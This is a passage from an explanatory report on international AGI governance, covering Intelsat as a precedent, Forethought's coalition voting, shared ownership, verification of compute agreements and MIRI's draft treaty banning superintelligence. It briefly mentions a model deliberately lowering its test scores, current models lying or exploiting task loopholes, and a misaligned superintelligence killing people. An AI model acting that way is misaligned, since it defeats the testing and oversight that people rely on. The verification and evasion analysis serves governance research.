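MacAskill and Rose Hadshar prefer a precedent in which the leading country did share. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), they describe Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. The United States was well ahead in the technology and could have built the system alone, but in 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to build one with other countries. Two years later, the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement. The first satellite went up in 1965, and the system covered the globe by 1969.

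Members invested money, used the satellites and shared the returns and the inventions. Each country's share of the votes depended on its expected use, which gave the United States 60.1% at the start and never less than 50.5%. For 14 kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European votes. For certain decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members could not agree within 60 days. Those three countries could supply that, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely.

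The United States got favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. It expected its technical lead to shrink and cared most about the early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the US share of votes at 40% and ended COMSAT's role as manager.

The United States acted mainly out of self-interest. It wanted to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War, and imposing an American system on them would have undermined that. It also needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them. The likely alternative was a private monopoly run by the telephone company AT&T, which had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries.

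Intelsat is good evidence that a leading state will accept partners, and even a smaller vote later, when it needs something from them. It is weaker evidence about a rival, because the Soviet Union stayed out and launched a competing system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik remained small and could never have given Moscow power over the United States. A Chinese superintelligence project that started late might be far more dangerous. Armed forces also ran their own satellite systems outside Intelsat, and a similar arrangement for AI would defeat the purpose of a monopoly.

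The promise to renegotiate might not work for an AI project either. American negotiators accepted a smaller share because they expected to become weaker. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to accept a similar deal if its dominance in AI is growing. The draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of the creation of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then the United States might need its partners much less and have less reason to keep its commitments to them.

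### Who would control the coalition

The founding members of Forethought's proposed project would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply. Taiwan is even more important to the chip supply, but MacAskill leaves it out to make it easier for China to join. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. It would eventually build superintelligence.

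The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Later members could buy another 23%, and the remaining 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that have stopped unauthorized training of frontier models and have not attacked a member. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or which goals to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

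If votes follow these shares exactly, the founders together have 67%, just over two-thirds, and everyone else has 33%, just short of the share needed to block a decision. Even if China bought every share on sale and won the support of every other later member, it could not block anything the founders agreed on. The United States could block any major decision by itself.

Companies can buy equity but get no votes, which could increase the United States' share of the vote further. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only the remaining equity, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to reach the two-thirds threshold alone. The only real check on it would then be the rule that six of the nine founders must agree. That rule is in MacAskill's summary of the proposal but missing from the voting clause of the draft treaty, and any government thinking of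 joining should probably insist on restoring it.

A non-member in good standing would get cheap, restricted access to the models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Half of the 10% equity reserve would be split equally among qualifying countries and half in proportion to population. If every country qualified, China would receive about 0.9% of the equity. It could buy more by joining, but it would remain in second place, a position Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse.

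MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes that Washington would not accept its membership. He prefers this design to a global one led by the United Nations partly because it seems more feasible and concedes less to authoritarian governments, but he admits that it could lead to racing or conflict. Forethought describes most of *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) as closer to work in progress and says it does not plan to take it further for now.

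### Could somebody outside go faster?

A joint project may well be slow, because governments would argue over the budget and the staff, and careful testing takes time. If the project starts two years ahead of an outsider but works at half the outsider's pace, its lead shrinks by half a year each year, and the outsider catches up after four years. An outsider that steals the model and has enough chips to run it catches up immediately.

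Forethought proposes that the project fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so that it could slow down at the most dangerous points. If algorithms keep improving at their historical rate, a threefold advantage equals about a year of progress and a tenfold one about two. MacAskill acknowledges that larger runs would also bring AGI sooner, but says he would gladly make that trade for more control over when to stop and start.

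To China, a coalition that gives the United States most of the votes and spends ten times as much as anyone else to reach superintelligence first might look a lot like the crash programme that Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage. The coalition would give China a new reason to race unless China joined or felt safe outside it.

If everyone complies with a worldwide monopoly, slow decisions matter much less because no competitor can benefit from them. But governments would have to find any hidden project, and a ban enforced through data centres does little to stop people from discovering better algorithms. One reader made this objection to *A Narrow Path* in a comment on its published summary. Another reader proposed that GUARD, the paper's joint laboratory, raise money by selling shares and access to its models. This would help pay for the work but also give the laboratory a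 commercial reason to hurry.

Hausenloy and colleagues warn that safety research could leak. If the consortium found a way to get today's capabilities from a smaller model, outsiders could apply the same method to their largest models. They therefore want strict control over publication, a site cut off from the internet, and prison for staff who reveal secrets. They cite the Manhattan Project, which hid its purpose from the public while employing about 130,000 people at its peak. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. If China were a full partner, it would have less need for spies, but an international staff might give other countries more opportunities to spy.

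### Could a member seize the result?

Putting all advanced AI in one project also creates a single target for capture. Hausenloy and colleagues would place the project in a neutral country, and suggest Singapore because it has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Seizing the system by force would then require attacking a third country, which everyone would notice. But Singapore could not hold off a great power for long, so the location would deter an attack only if attacking destroyed the system's value or prompted the other members to intervene.

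MacAskill would put half of the coalition's data centres in the United States, which would make the project more attractive to Washington but also easier to seize. To guard against seizure, he proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

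The kill switches and encryption would probably stop a clumsy takeover, but a well-planned one might disconnect the switches first, or begin while the founders had the model unlocked and running. If each of the nine governments had a working kill switch, any one of them could halt the project, and hackers would have nine targets. MacAskill proposes the encryption only if it proves technically feasible. His earlier paper with Hadshar leaves open whether members could enforce anything against a partner that had gained a decisive lead.

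People inside the project might also try to seize it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a team that monitors risks independently of the people managing them. It also recommends detailed plans for responding to theft of model weights, threats of military action and internal power grabs. The draft treaty would forbid making the AI loyal to any one country or person, which might be the strongest protection if anyone could verify it.

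MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single country is. Each member would fear domination by the others and demand checks, and few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the typical member would resist a leader who did. The argument is less reassuring because the members would have unequal power. Under his voting rules, the United States alone decides most questions, so a bad American president would matter much more than a bad leader anywhere else in the coalition.

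### Why the leader might share

American companies are ahead, but MacAskill argues that the United States would still gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips by giving other countries a say. Allies have most to offer on chips, because the most advanced chip factories need machines made by the Dutch company ASML. The United States therefore depends on its partners far more than it did for satellites.

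The allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI, stop their citizens from working on American projects, or build a rival project. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that countries other than the United States and China could probably pool enough compute to produce frontier models within a few years, though keeping up would take much more investment. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in these countries. Public AI (2025) describes a similar plan as an "Airbus for AI", after the European aircraft maker that grew to compete with Boeing.

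A third laboratory would give these countries something to bargain with, but if the bargaining failed, it would add another competitor to the race. The harsher threats are hard to believe at present, partly because many of the countries that would make them rely on American military protection. MacAskill concedes that the threats may seem unlikely, but expects governments to behave differently if they think AGI is near and fear losing all their power. He adds that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the coalition asks so little of the United States.

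Washington would give up little by joining, because it would keep most of its control. That is a strength of the plan as an agreement among allies, but the plan would do less to reassure Beijing, because China fears American control.

### Shares instead of votes

Bostrom would leave development to one or more companies and encourage people around the world to buy their shares. Governments would regulate the companies, perhaps in partnership with them, and could add international agreements where feasible. He argues that this is more practical than a project modelled on Intelsat or the Manhattan Project, especially if time is short. Companies and stock markets already exist, and investors can buy in without waiting for a treaty.

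Shared ownership would make losing the race less damaging. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the country whose company builds it and nothing to its rival. If investors in each country own 30% of the other's company, the winner keeps 70 and the loser gets 30. The difference between winning and losing falls from 100 to 40, so each side has less reason to take risks to win.

However, shares divide profits much better than power. Chinese investors could grow rich from an American company whose AI still left their government at the mercy of the US government. If half of the 100 is the military and political advantage of controlling superintelligence, only the other half can be shared, so the winner gets 85 and the loser 15, a difference of 70.

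The host government could also confiscate foreign owners' shares just as they became valuable. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* includes measures to reduce this risk. Paying large dividends early would also help, since a government cannot easily take back money that has already left the country. Chinese investors would first need permission to buy shares, however. The US government already screens foreign investment in sensitive technology, and it would almost certainly refuse to let them own 30% of a leading AI company.

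## Checking an agreement between states that do not trust each other

Every settlement depends to some extent on each government finding out what the other is building in secret, which they cannot learn just by sharing votes or profits. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how Washington and Beijing could each confirm that the other was keeping an agreement. They assume that the likely cheater is a government with billions of dollars to spend and physical access to its own chips, a much tougher opponent than a company trying to evade a regulator. Aaron Scher later helped write the draft treaty forbidding superintelligence.

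### What a count of chips leaves out

Inspectors would start with chips because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. The chips also draw a lot of power. Analysts use the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, as a unit of measurement, and 10,000 of them need about 10 megawatts around the clock.

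Scher and Thiergart propose tracking the chips rather than the data centres that house them. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and more than 80% of the power they used in 2024 went to work other than AI. Some run classified government networks, which no state would want foreigners to inspect.

Even a complete register of chips would not show what the chips were computing. Training a model and running a finished one, which engineers call inference, both consist of basic arithmetic. An operator might disguise training as inference by making it about 20% slower, a delay that a government could easily tolerate.

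A register would also not show research on algorithms, which lets a country do more with the chips it has already declared. A cheating government could also divide a training run that needed 100,000 H100s among 20 sites with 5,000 each. It could afford this even if it cost 30% more, and each site would use only about as much power as 5,500 American homes.

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country's declared computations took place as described and that the resulting models follow the rules. They also have to rule out undeclared computing, in spare hours at known data centres or at hidden ones. A cheater will try to evade whichever check is weaker, so excellent monitoring of known sites achieves little if a country can hide a large one.

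### Tracing chips and searching for hidden ones

To trace new chips, factories would register with a central verifier, and companies would document each transfer until the chips reached a data centre. Inspectors there would check serial numbers against a register of owners and locations. These checks would detect smuggling and unreported production, but they would also reveal how much compute a country had and where, which its armed forces might prefer to keep secret. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up the register and the counts within a year.

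Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. But Epoch had identified the physical locations of only 15% of the total.

Chips could report their own locations. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal and time its reply to calculate the farthest away it could be. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make a different chip answer in the original's place. Scher and Thiergart expect this method to take two to four years to develop.

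Satellites and spies can look for undeclared sites without the host's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test of satellite detection in which a classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Larger sites are easier to identify because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or big water-cooled plants, which look odd on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

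Electricity records are similarly limited, because an investigator would need the utility's cooperation to see them and would then still have to work out which customers were running AI. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and cryptocurrency mines and smelters also draw steady power.

These results assume that no state is trying to hide sites. If one is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think hiding one near the upper end would be difficult. They also warn that their 10,000-chip limit rests on a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Satellite images show little beyond buildings and equipment, while spies can learn far more, including how to copy a rival's models. A government may also be unable to share evidence from spies without exposing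 its source.

### Inspectors on site

At declared data centres, inspectors could count chips, install cameras and watch what goes in and out. Washington and Moscow agreed to comparable monitoring in the START treaties. Existing technology would detect anyone removing or rewiring chips. Inspections would reveal a site's hardware and layout but need not reveal any code.

Inspectors could also confirm that a data centre was unplugged, which is probably the most convincing evidence that it isn't training anything. But unplugging it also stops every legitimate service running there.

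Inspectors could read the code on working chips to find out what the chips are doing. This needs no new technology, but it exposes algorithms, models and possibly military work. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might live on site with limited contact with home. Because the field moves fast, the secrets they had seen might be obsolete within months or a couple of years. This arrangement seems to demand a lot of both the inspectors and their hosts, but it may be the only option if governments need an agreement before better instruments are ready.

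### Devices that record or limit computing

One of the simplest devices would limit how much data passes between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas 128 well-connected chips can run a finished model and send out little more than text. A tight limit on traffic between groups would block large training runs but let chatbots keep running. Scher and Thiergart think existing network equipment could enforce the limit within a year, with cameras to confirm that nobody had added a cable. Inspectors would not need to see any code. But the limit might also block services that produce images or video, and better methods of distributed training might get around it.

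Other devices would record what the chips do. Some Nvidia chips already offer confidential computing, which keeps data secret during a computation and can certify which code ran. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, see this as a promising starting point but doubt that states could quickly agree on new features inside advanced chips. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it, so neither the United States nor China could be sure that the other's design had no back door.

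Both sides could more easily trust a separate device, since it could use older, simpler chips that they inspected or made together. In one design, a small processor sits in a sealed box with the AI chip. The processor can compare the chip's memory with the declared work or restrict which other chips it communicates with, and the box destroys the AI chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart expect this design to take one to three years. Harack and colleagues think some external devices might need only several months of focused effort.

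*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would record a hash, a short fingerprint of the data that doesn't reveal its contents. An auditor could later demand the original data, check it against the fingerprint and examine it in a secure facility. This would make it hard to send out the results of a secret computation, though guards would still have to stop people from carrying them out on a disk. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

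Researchers are also testing whether power use reveals what a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 during training, inference and other work, including training hidden in work the operator had declared as ordinary service. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also studies how to identify a computation from physical signals. A bench test on one chip does not show that the method would work in a huge data centre whose owner is trying to cheat.

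Scher and Thiergart suggest making power measurements more reliable by letting inspectors see the code briefly. The inspectors would record the power pattern of an approved computation and afterwards check only that the pattern stayed the same. The operator would have to show them the code again whenever it introduced a new kind of computation.

The methods that an ambitious treaty needs most are among the least mature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes meters built into chips, proof of how a model was trained, and hardware off-switches as being in the research stage. Whoever controls an off-switch could also use it as a weapon, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

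### Rerunning part of a declared computation

A data centre can keep a log of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way. A verifier picks a few segments of the run, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. This takes much less compute than the original run, and it can confirm both how the operator trained the model and how big the run was.

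A verifier who repeats randomly chosen stretches of a log is much more likely to catch an operator who has falsified many stretches than one who has falsified few. Suppose the log has 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeats 100. If 10 are false, the chance of finding at least one is about 65%, and if 30 are false, it is about 96%.

The log contains everything a rival would need to copy the model, so Harack and colleagues propose rerunning the work in a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard. The original computers would produce fingerprints of the data during the original run, so the operator couldn't substitute a false log later. The neutral computers would report only whether the run followed the rules.

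Some of the necessary software already works between organisations that want to cooperate. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected one another's code and ran it on private data without revealing the data. He thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not count on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China. Scher and Thiergart estimate that rerunning will be ready for use in a treaty in one to five years.

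Even an accurate log may not account for everything the chips did. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that needs 10<sup>25</sup> operations in theory may use 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A cheater could claim to have repeated calculations and use the extra capacity for something else. The difference, 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, is more than it took to train DeepSeek-R1.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

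People can report things that don't show up in a count of chips, such as a new algorithm or an order to falsify a log. Scher and Thiergart would let international inspectors interview researchers in a neutral place, with guarantees of the researchers' safety. Whistleblowers would get asylum and a reporting channel that their own government could not monitor. The inspectors could also track where leading researchers work, since only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or advanced chips.

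Governments could introduce these measures within a year, and they have used similar ones before. Nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues note that this depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. An interview could also expose anything the researcher knows, so the questions would have to stay narrow and the answers private. Better lie detectors might help, but a government could also use them to hunt for dissidents.

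### An agreement in which China checks the United States

Scher and Thiergart imagine a mostly one-way agreement in a scenario set in early 2026. An American company working with its government has built an AI that can do almost all remote work, and nobody has stolen it. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears an intelligence explosion and threatens war if American development continues. To avoid war, the two governments agree to let China check that American AI is advancing slowly. China might also receive older American models or a share of the economic gains.

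The proposals don't specify how China would check that the United States was complying. It would presumably start by counting chips. If the United States had 80% of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, it would have about 16 million. Missing 1% of them would leave about 160,000 unmonitored, more than enough for the 100,000-chip training run in the earlier example. China would want records from the chip factories, but many of those are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory, so an international body would probably have to inspect the factories instead of China.

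A limit on training would not be enough, because the AI that frightens China already exists. Thousands of copies of it could do AI research, and running them is inference, which the limits on data traffic deliberately allow. China would need to know where every copy was running and what it was working on. The most promising way to establish this is to confine the model to a few guarded data centres and monitor all its work there. Those data centres would also hold the secrets the United States least wants China to see, so rerunning a sample of the work in a neutral facility would be much more acceptable to the United States than letting Chinese inspectors read everything.

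China could also test the best American model every few months to see how quickly it was improving. Fingerprints could confirm that the model tested was the one in use. But the company, or the model itself, might deliberately lower its scores, and testers often fail to discover everything a model can do. If the Americans secretly used a better model widely in the economy, China might notice the effects, but it would be less likely to notice a model used only for AI research.

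A state that wanted to cheat might therefore avoid the big data centres and look for better algorithms on a small scale, at an unregistered site or with spare capacity in an approved computation. It would keep the results secret until the agreement ended. If the United States did this, it could then train a much stronger model on the same chips that China had been counting. Interviews might uncover this, but if AI did most of the research, very few people would need to know about it.

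The United States would also have better AI for defeating China's monitoring instruments. Today's most ambitious state hacking operations might take the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years. Scher and Thiergart suggest that with human-level AI, such an operation might involve 100,000 expert AI systems. They think trying to design safeguards now that would withstand superintelligence is probably futile. China would be wise to rely as much as possible on simple measures, such as cutting cables and turning chips off, and to agree on them before the American lead in AI became too large.

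### What each kind of settlement has to reveal

| Settlement | What the other side needs to see | Main methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of sabotage | Large sites and signs of a bid for dominance | Satellites and intelligence | In use, but weak at showing what chips compute |
| Joint project | Work inside the project, and any rival work outside | Members' staff inside; chip tracing and searches outside | Mostly ready inside; as for a ban outside |
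| Ban | All significant groups of chips, and that none is doing forbidden work | Chip tracing, inspectors, cameras and shutdowns | Mostly ready at known sites; weak for small hidden ones |
| Shared pace | What the permitted computations do and how capable the models are | Recording devices, reruns, model tests and interviews | Partly in use, but mostly prototypes and designs |

A government that relies on sabotage usually has to monitor its rival without the rival's cooperation. It can see a data centre being built, but Harack and colleagues think spying is unlikely to give a reliable, continuous view of the computations inside.

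Members of a joint project can place their own people inside it. Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool resources as verifiable today, and cite the European Coal and Steel Community as a precedent for states sharing control of industries central to their security. Verifying that members have pooled resources does not rule out one of them also running a secret project at home, so a joint project that claims a monopoly needs the same searches as a ban.

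A ban is simpler to check at known sites because inspectors can shut down any chips they are unsure about. Finding the other sites is harder, especially if the ban has a low compute threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous AI needs less compute. They add that inspectors who trace every new chip only have to search for chips that were already hidden when the agreement began. Signing the agreement earlier would leave fewer hidden chips to find.

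A shared pace is the hardest arrangement to verify, because the chips keep running and the rules change as the models improve. Harack and colleagues say that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but probably could after five years of serious effort, even if algorithms improve quickly and training spreads across many small sites. Governments that wanted a shared pace sooner would have to let inspectors see more of their code or turn off more of their chips.

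## A treaty that forbids superintelligence

In November 2025, the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would ban superintelligence. Scher and colleagues have since revised it. Under its fifteen articles, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from becoming generally more capable until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

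Article I forbids members to build superintelligence or let anyone in their territory build it. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test whether an AI meets that definition, so the rest of the draft restricts the large training runs, large chip clusters and research on better methods that go into building such a system.

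### What the limits would allow

The numbers below come from the latest version. Scher and colleagues describe them as best guesses that negotiators would have to study and revise.

| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training a new model | 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it; approved techniques only |
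| Training a new model | Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Forbidden |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 Nvidia H100s' worth of processing power, or 1,280 gigabytes of memory | Only at registered, monitored sites |
| Running an existing model | Any | Allowed if inspectors can confirm what the chips are doing |

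DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted training compute, so these rules would have prohibited it. They would also have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by 2025. The first was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

People could keep using all of these models, because the ban applies only to new training. Companies could modify them only slightly, with at most a fortieth of the compute that DeepSeek-R1 took. The treaty's technical body could permit larger training runs for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

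A limit on compute does not hold capability at a fixed level. If the compute needed for a given capability has kept falling by two-thirds each year, a developer in late 2026 could match GPT-4 with roughly a fiftieth of the compute OpenAI used, which the limit would probably allow.

The chip limit helps enforce the training limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with an unregistered cluster of that size could run small experiments but could not practically break the ban. Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and start monitoring it. That deadline seems very optimistic, since Scher and colleagues themselves expect groups of fewer than 100 chips to be quite hard to find.

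Registered chips could become dangerous much faster. At the same speed, a government that expelled its inspectors and took over 100,000 registered H100s would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under three hours and 10<sup>27</sup> in about four months. If the members had scrapped their chips and chip factories instead, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so people would not lose the AI they already use.

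### Two governments with a veto each

An Executive Council would run the treaty, and at first only the United States and China would sit on it. The council would decide by consensus, and either member could overrule the technical body that does the daily work.

These vetoes make the treaty easier for Washington and Beijing to sign but harder to enforce against them. A member that suspects a hidden project can request a challenge inspection, which gives inspectors access to the site within 24 hours. But the Council has to approve each inspection, so either power could veto one on its own territory.

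*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same training limits but has a council of 15 countries. A majority of the council could order an inspection, even of an American or Chinese site. That would improve enforcement, though neither power seems likely to accept it.

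The institute's version relies instead on the two powers watching each other. Both would keep using their own satellites and spies, and the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both of them. Other members would therefore be sending sensitive data to two foreign governments without a vote on the rules.

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that members lift the ban once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems, agree on methods that work for superintelligence, and have a globally monitored project ready to proceed cautiously. Scher and colleagues would also want strong controls on misuse. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

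None of these conditions appears in the fifteen articles. Lifting the ban would require the Council's consent, so either power could keep it in force after the other had decided the danger was over. A country that expected to lose a renewed race would have reason to keep the ban in place.

A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to surrender or disable all its registered chips and chip-making equipment. A great power that had decided to build superintelligence would be unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could put kill switches in each other's data centres to make leaving harder, but left this out of the draft.

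### States that stay out, and Article XII

Members would normally not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that refused to join. Those countries could still rent computing power in monitored data centres abroad. If a country seemed to be working toward superintelligence, members would respond with trade sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

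If these measures failed, or there was no time to try them, Article XII would let any member use force by sabotaging the project with a cyberattack, seizing the chips or destroying them in a military strike. The member would need credible evidence that someone was breaking the treaty's limits or was about to, and its action would have to be necessary and proportionate. It would have to say publicly what it was attacking and what would end the attack, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack, even if they were the target.

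Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the 1998 bombing of Iraq, which had failed to comply with weapons inspectors, and the 2025 Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities. They acknowledge that precedents show a measure is feasible, not that it will be effective.

MAIM threatens similar attacks but leaves each state to judge when a rival has gone too far, whereas Article XII enforces a rule that the members have agreed on. The draft presumes that any unauthorised work beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a government caught training a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could not defend itself by saying that it only wanted a better chatbot. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, had criticised MAIM for drawing its line too late and where rivals could not easily monitor it. The draft's limits on training and chips are much clearer than MAIM's line.

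In a dispute between the United States and China, however, the treaty would leave much to each side's judgement. A member may attack before anyone else has examined its evidence. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but China could veto a finding against itself if it had struck an American data centre. The two governments would at least have inspectors' reports and an agreed definition of the offence to argue about, which they would lack under MAIM.

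A country outside the treaty would face a rule made by other countries. The draft cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how far a state may act before one happens. Attacking a nuclear-armed outsider such as Russia would be about as dangerous under Article XII as under MAIM.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

The argument for a halt starts from the claim that a misaligned superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Developers cannot read a model's goals from its weights, or edit the weights to give it better goals. Today's models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite developers' efforts to prevent this. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill people to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

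Many AI researchers think this is less likely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents put the risk lower. The faults of current models show that training is unreliable, but not whether researchers could fix it in time.

Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This is a good reason to give up a lot for safety, but only if the ban makes people safer.

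Suppose that open development has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that under a ban there is a one-in-five chance that a secret project builds superintelligence anyway, and that this superintelligence, built in haste and isolation, has a 40% chance of killing everyone. The ban then reduces the risk from 10% to 8%. If the chances of killing everyone are instead 90% in the open and 95% in secret, and the chance of a secret project stays the same, the ban reduces the risk from 90% to 19%. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who consider catastrophe nearly certain find a ban much more attractive. Those who put the risk at 10% need to be much more confident that inspectors would catch a cheater.

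The same disagreement affects how long the halt should last. Some researchers hope that AI could soon do most alignment research, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt this because early systems may not be good enough at the work and more capable ones may be too dangerous to use. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and they prefer a treaty that can last for decades. AI 2040 also has a long shutdown option, called Plan S.

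### What the two powers would give up

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States halted alone, others would reach today's frontier in only about six months. If China halted too but nobody restrained other countries, they think it would take a couple of years. Both figures are rough guesses and do not cover the time needed to build superintelligence, but they support the view that a lasting halt has to be global.

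Scher and colleagues concede the obvious objection in Washington, that the United States would lose its lead. They also concede that the treaty would give up beneficial AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing is worse.

The lost benefits could be large. The treaty would leave narrow medical systems alone, but it would stop companies from building better general-purpose models, which might speed up research in every field at once. Some people might die who would have been saved by a treatment discovered a decade earlier. How much these losses should count depends mostly on whether one thinks the better models could be built safely.

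China might also object. Everyone could keep existing models but no one could train better ones, so American companies would keep whatever advantage they had when the treaty took effect. If Goldstein and Salib are right that China will refuse permanent second place, this could be a serious obstacle. But Beijing would no longer have to fear that the gap would grow into a decisive lead, and a government worried about domination may care more about that than about having the best models.

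### Could they bring in everyone else?

Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to join if the United States and China do, because the two have enormous influence and could offer cooperating countries security and access to AI infrastructure. The draft also suggests treating Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, the way nuclear inspectors already do. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles and lets inspectors in.

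That treaty's record is also the main reason to doubt that a ban on superintelligence would hold. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the treaty, and North Korea left it and built them despite sanctions. The world has survived these failures, but the institute thinks it might not survive even one failure of a ban on superintelligence. Advanced chips are harder to make than the draft's critics sometimes suppose, and a small country could not easily replace its foreign suppliers. However, China is developing its own supply chain, and over several decades other countries might do the same.

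### Could governments police research?

Limits on training compute would gradually become less effective if researchers kept finding better algorithms. On the historical trend, a model that needs 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train today would fall below the ban's compute limit in about two years and could escape monitoring in a little over six. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress.

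Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on better AI chips and on methods for training across scattered sites. Members could not fund, teach or publish work in the prohibited categories. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in related fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

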